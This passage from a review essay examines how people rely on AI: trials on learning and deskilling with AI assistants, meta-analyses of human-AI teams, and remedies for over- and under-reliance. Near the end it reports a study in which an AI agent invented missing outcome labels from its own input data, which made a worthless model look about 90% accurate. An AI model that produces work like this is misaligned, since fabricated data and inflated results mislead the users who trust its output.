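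The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and retrieve records, handling any that were missing. All of them had instructions and web search, and a random half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on how Trio works, what given pieces of code do and why faulty code fails.

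The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time limit may have made this difference look smaller, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

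The largest gap was on the questions about faulty code, which are the closest to checking an AI's work. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned by fixing these errors themselves. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it by varying how many errors people ran into.

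How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
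| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups scored about 69% on average, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so thinking about the code seems to be what helped. The people who relied on the AI to check their work were the slowest and scored the lowest.

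But the programmers chose these approaches themselves. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or already known more about this kind of programming. Each group had only two to seven people, so one or two unusual scores could change an average considerably. To test whether asking for explanations preserves learning, researchers would have to tell a random half of AI users to ask for them.

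The trial also tested people only minutes after an hour's work. The researchers paid them a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, whereas someone who needs Trio for a job may return to it for months and fill the gaps. On the other hand, the assistant only answered questions in a chat. Today's coding agents can do the whole task with much less user involvement, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with them.

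### What 319 workers reported

The survey by Lee and colleagues covers many more occupations than these two cases. Participants described 936 real tasks for which they had used generative AI, and said whether they had thought critically about each one, for example by setting clear goals or checking the answer. They reported thinking critically about 59% of the tasks. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it themselves, and that they could evaluate the AI's answer.

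With other factors held constant, each extra point of confidence in the AI halved the odds that someone reported critical thinking. Each extra point of self-confidence raised the odds by about 30%, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the answer raised them by about 36%. If a person had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task, one more point of confidence in the AI would reduce that chance to 43%, while one more point of self-confidence would instead increase it to 66%. People's general trust in AI made no measurable difference after the analysis accounted for how confident they were on the particular task.

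These results don't show that AI makes people worse at thinking, because nobody tested the participants' thinking. To show a loss of ability, researchers have to test people without AI before and after a period of using it, and preferably compare them with people who didn't use it. Each participant answered the survey only once, and all of them used AI at least weekly.

Less critical thinking may also have been the right choice. Some participants saw no need for it because the task was trivial, such as summarising the minutes of a meeting. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that others confused putting less effort into the whole task with putting less effort into thinking about it. The survey can't show whether people check less because they are confident in the AI, or lose confidence in it because they check and find mistakes. Self-confidence can also differ from competence, as it did among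 the overconfident forecasters.

The survey is more informative about why people don't check the AI's answers. Of the 319 participants, 58 described obstacles to checking, such as knowing too little about the subject. One said it was hard to tell whether a translation or the solution to a maths problem was right. People who know too little to check an answer haven't necessarily lost that knowledge by using AI, since they may never have had it.

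### Less effort, less learning and lost skill

Warnings that AI is "deskilling" workers often combine three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others:

| Claim | What would test it | Evidence here |
|---|---|---|
| People put less effort into a task | Observing or asking them during the work | Workers report it, and programmers with AI spent less time actively coding |
| People learn less from the task | A test without AI soon afterwards | A randomised trial found it over about an hour |
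| People lose a skill they already had | Tests without AI before and after a long period of use | A drop in Poland with several possible causes, and no clear loss in Norway |

The first claim is the best supported, but it isn't concerning by itself, because people delegate work to save effort. In Lee's survey, AI made it easier to recall facts in 72% of the cases that participants rated, but easier to evaluate ideas and check quality in only 55%. In about 16%, evaluation took more effort than without AI.

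The evidence for the second claim is good but covers only a short period. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for signs of the claimed effect over several years in the records of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Yao argues that two programmers can submit equally good AI-assisted work even if one used AI to support practice and the other used it to avoid practice. Supervised contests that ban AI seem to admit the first kind of programmer and exclude the second. If so, an employer who looks only at AI-assisted work may not notice who has stopped learning. But Yao inferred how people used AI from their records, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

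The third claim has the weakest evidence, and an early result from programming points the other way. *AI and jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which found that less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code when Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. If they had already lost basic skills, they should have struggled. But ChatGPT had existed for only a few months, so the study provides little evidence about people who have used AI for years.

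A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members do. Imagine a firm with ten senior developers who can all find faults in code without AI and never get worse at it. Two retire each year, and their replacements have always had AI find the faults for them. After five years, nobody at the firm can find faults unaided. Bainbridge worried about the same thing happening with the second generation of plant operators. Studies of experienced people like the Polish doctors can't detect this kind of loss, so the evidence on learning may matter more than the evidence on deskilling for whether people will be able to check AI's work in the future.

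### Which skills does checking still need?

Some skills aren't worth preserving. A bookkeeper can forget how to do long division because her calculator doesn't make mistakes and she can always buy another. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because they judged that people can easily fix syntax errors with a web search or an AI.

The case for giving up a skill depends on how often people will have to work without the tool. Suppose AI caused the whole Polish drop of six percentage points, and a hospital does 10,000 colonoscopies a year. If its AI is unavailable for 1% of them, doctors will miss adenomas in about six more patients a year, which might not justify a monthly day of practice without AI. If the AI is unavailable for half of them, doctors will miss adenomas in about 300 more patients a year.

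Even if the AI never breaks down, its users may need the skill to notice when it is wrong. How much skill they need depends on the kind of error. When the software marks a harmless fold as a growth, the doctor can look at that spot and decide, but she can find a growth it missed only by searching the whole lining herself. Catching false alarms takes only part of the skill of doing the work, while catching omissions takes nearly all of it. Similarly, a developer reading code won't notice that it lacks a check on who may read a customer's file unless she knows the check belongs there.

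Some skills remain necessary because the tool doesn't cover them. Software can mark only what the camera shows. Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025), in another letter on the Polish study, point out that current systems don't warn the doctor when she has exposed too little of the lining. Similarly, developers still have to know what a program is for. In Anthropic's records, experts got more work out of each instruction, which suggests that such knowledge helps people direct an agent as well as check it.

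AI also lets people take on work they never learned to do. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI for work previously beyond their reach. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply a skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so the developer has to judge it. These developers have no existing skill to preserve, so they have to learn enough to check the work. The library trial suggests that they won't if they simply let the AI do it.

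A dependable tool reduces the need to search for omissions, because there are almost none to find. But somebody has to establish that the tool is dependable. A hospital can find out how many growths its software misses only if some doctors can still find them without it. The hospital may not need every doctor to keep that skill, as long as the ones who keep it examine enough patients to measure the software's errors, and repeat the measurement whenever the supplier changes the software.

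## Pooled results and tested remedies

Keeping people able to check an AI's work is useful only if their checks improve the result. A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. The participants in the kidney trial didn't achieve it, because they did better with GPT-5 than without it but worse than GPT-5 alone. This pattern is typical in pooled results from many experiments.

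### A hundred and six experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how widely they vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is ten points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

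| People and AI together, compared with | g | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| The better of the two, when people were better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
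| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 of the 370 results and could be zero, although the difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant.

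The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. People scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI. They would have scored higher by copying the AI, because they rejected four more of its right answers than its wrong ones per 100 reviews. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 wrong answers per 100 pictures.

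Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, people are worst at noticing an AI's mistakes on the tasks they do poorly themselves, which are the tasks where they have the most reason to use one.

Complementarity isn't always the right standard. If the law requires a person to decide, the useful comparison is between people with AI and people without it. It may also be worth involving a person who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a few very serious errors.

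### Newer AI, the same pattern

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review couldn't generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore pooled 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, range −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown since the 2024 review.

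Only 54 experiments in the new review measured the AI alone, so the comparison with the better of human or AI alone uses only those 54. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The review leaves out work that hasn't passed peer review, so it probably contains few results from the latest models.

Experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results than those that didn't. This finding is exploratory, and tasks that divide easily may suit AI better. The earlier 2024 review included only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear gain. Still, the newer finding agrees with the chest X-ray study, in which Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone.

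### Which error is more common?

When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person may have rejected too much good advice, accepted too much bad advice, or both. The bookkeeper scored five points below the AI after accepting 13 wrong labels and rejecting 12 right ones. Researchers disagree about which error is generally more common.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calls over-reliance the most frequent error in experiments with AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found more under-reliance (3.9%) than over-reliance (1.7%) when 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI agents. The teams gave an answer, saw suggestions from two agents and settled on a final answer. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the agents repeated the team's wrong answer.

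In another part of the same game, agents could answer without consulting their team unless the team had muted them. Compared with the best timing, teams muted an agent too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. So the same players erred more often toward over-reliance when they delegated and toward under-reliance when they weighed suggestions.

The balance between over-reliance and under-reliance also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a person accepts 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the AI is right half the time, she accepts 40 wrong answers and rejects five right ones per 100. If it is right 95% of the time, she accepts four wrong answers and rejects nine or ten right ones. With these same habits, under-reliance becomes the more common error once the AI is right more than about 89% of the time.

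Experiments with many planted errors therefore make over-reliance look more common than it is. Incident reports do too, because people seldom report cases in which somebody ignored a correct answer. This affects the work of Ibrahim and colleagues, who used language models to find cases of over-reliance among 1,339 reported AI incidents. Under-reliance is more common than over-reliance for some tasks and accurate systems, but the evidence doesn't support this as a general rule.

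### What a remedy should change

Calibrated reliance requires people to tell right output from wrong, so a remedy should do more than make them accept less. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 60% | 80 |
| Remedy that makes people accept less of everything | 70% | 40% | 68 |
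| Remedy that helps people spot errors | 90% | 40% | 84 |

Both remedies cut over-reliance from 60% to 40%, but one of them makes decisions much worse. A study that measured only over-reliance would not detect this difference.

### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people notice an AI's errors, on the reasoning that a bad answer ought to come with a bad explanation. About 100 online workers in each condition judged whether beer reviews were positive, did the same for book reviews, or answered law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as they were, so copying its answers would not have been an easy way to score well.

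On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI 84%. Together they scored 89% when the AI showed its answer and its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. The pairs scored higher than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve the pairs' scores on any of them.

On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, because people accepted more of its answers in both cases. On book reviews, however, highlighting the AI's reasons improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the AI less.

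They also tried an AI that gave reasons for its answer when it was confident and for two opposing answers when it wasn't. People agreed with it less often when it was unsure, but that could help only if they then found a better answer, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that had reported that explanations helped, and in all of them the AI performed much better than the people. In one study, people working alone spotted 51% of deceptive reviews, the AI alone spotted 87%, and the two together spotted 75%. Anything that leads people to accept more of the AI's advice will raise their score in such a task. This could also explain why explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 review.

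Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that most explanations fail because reading them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They had people find the correct exit from a maze with four possible exits, helped by a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could catch the error by following the path.

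The highlighted path made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, which people could solve themselves. On the largest mazes it reduced over-reliance, and a further analysis found that accuracy also rose, which suggests that people were spotting errors rather than just accepting fewer of the AI's answers. When the AI described its path in words, such as "left, left, up", over-reliance was no lower than without an explanation, presumably because following the words through a maze is slow. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

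The two studies are consistent if explanations help only when they make answers easier to check. For the bookkeeper, a paragraph on why an invoice counts as a long-term asset may take as long to assess as the invoice itself. A highlight on the line that reads "annual service" would let her see at once that the label is wrong. But Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. A language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and reading that reason may not expose the error, however little time it takes.

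*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on decisions about tutoring. Written explanations reduced under-reliance, meaning participants rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers, but highlighting made no significant difference. This result alone doesn't show that the explanations improved anyone's judgement, because people who accept every answer also have no under-reliance.

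### A first answer before the advice

People who work out their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested having people answer first, along with two other ways to make them think before accepting advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements with explanations, but it misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time.

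Some participants saw the AI's advice at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice or click a button to see it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between these three forcing designs and mainly report them together:

| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

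The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse in those cases than people without AI. Across all meals, the designs made almost no difference to accuracy. The figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which nearly cancelled the gain because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

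Forcing therefore seems to have reduced the influence of wrong advice more than that of right advice, and so to have helped people somewhat in telling the two apart. It would help more with an AI that was wrong more often, or in work where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Because the results are pooled, they don't isolate the effect of a first answer.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Participants rated how much they would like to use the system at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without. Neither this difference nor the difference in trust was statistically significant, though participants did find the forcing designs more complex. People who liked and trusted the AI more also did worse when it was wrong, but they may have followed it because they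 trusted it, whichever design they used.

The benefit was less even for fully correct answers, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of these answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among those who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% wasn't significant.

### Stated uncertainty and limits

The bookkeeper can use an AI's stated confidence to decide which invoices to check, but only if that confidence varies with the chance of error. In the quiz tournament, it hardly did. When the players and an AI agent disagreed, choosing an answer by the agent's stated confidence worked little better than chance. Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

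Better confidence figures may not be enough either. The 2024 review found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw a probability for every condition but did not become more accurate overall. However, *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's certainty reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the same study, charts of the AI's past performance seemed to make people rely on it more even when it was wrong.

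A developer can also warn people about a system's limits before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group's introduction explained that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the AI's result. Of the introductions tested, only this one reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance. The set of lesions people saw mattered much more, and their calibration didn't improve during the task. Participants rated their trust but didn't decide whether to act on the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would change which advice they accept.

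### Paying for accuracy

A person who doesn't know an answer can say so, but an AI usually offers one anyway. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used nearly always got wrong.

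In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it only 6%. A repeat with prepared AI answers gave 44% and 3%. Later experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for "I don't know". One of these, with 843 people, reminded them of the payment at every question:

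| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

Payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI by six percentage points, but they still gave that answer far less often than people without AI. Payment also reduced the number of questions on which they asked for advice, from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. In the final experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7%.

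With these payments, it makes sense for participants to answer only if they are more than 50% sure. At the rates in the table, paid participants with AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions, and those without it about three cents. In an experiment that also measured confidence, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, and those with AI rated theirs at 76. Payment barely changed the rating of those with AI.

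Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to answer. But people who expect an AI to be right most of the time have good reason to answer once they have seen its advice. The participants may have expected too much of this AI rather than forgotten how little they knew. Testing the same people with an AI that is usually right would help separate these explanations.

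The experiments also can't show whether payment helps people tell right advice from wrong. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, people who rejected more of it would do better even if they rejected it at random.

In one of the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 114 people worked with an AI that was usually right. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This fits the rule that checking is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the value of the time it takes. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always finds the right exit, a check is worth ten cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. At the study's usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts justify 30 seconds of checking and about half a second. However, the researchers report only how often people accepted wrong answers, so people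 may have accepted fewer right ones too.

### Do people get better at telling right from wrong?

| Remedy | Effect on accepting wrong output | Effect on accepting right output | Better at telling them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that take effort to check | Usually more | More | No |
| Explanations that expose errors | Less | Not reported, but accuracy rose on hard mazes | Probably |
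| First answers and other forcing designs | Less | Apparently somewhat less | A little |
| Stated uncertainty | Mixed results | Mixed results | Only if it varies with the chance of error |
| Payment for accuracy | Less | Not reported | Unknown |

The case is strongest for explanations that expose errors, because they left people less to work out for themselves. Payment gives people a reason to check but doesn't make checking easier, so it should work best alongside something that does, such as a link to the exact passage behind a claim.

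Most of this evidence comes from online workers or other lay people, and professionals may respond differently. In several conditions of *AI Knows Best?*, tutors rejected more correct answers than online participants did. Airline pilots in a simulator made about as many errors whether or not researchers held them accountable, but Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment in which accountability reduced such errors. Training also seems to have backfired for the consultants who learned to write prompts.

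Physicians and radiologists have used some of these designs in trials that didn't test them as remedies. The kidney specialists answered before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, and the Swedish radiologists looked at high-risk mammograms before they saw the AI's marks. Neither trial had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so we don't know whether delaying it helped. Only the Swedish trial involved real patients. The planned trial of coloured warnings would test stated uncertainty on physicians, but with written cases.

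The remedies also fit single answers better than the long pieces of work that agents now produce. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used an agent for 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so the agent tended to invent that information from the same figures it then used for its predictions. This made the model look about 90% accurate when it had predicted nothing. Eleven of the 15 participants who produced a trained model handed in work with this flaw. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce invalid work.

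It might have helped to have each person write a short first answer before the agent started, such as how they would tell who had left. Ma and colleagues didn't test this or any other remedy, but it would take a minute and concerns the point where most of the models went wrong.
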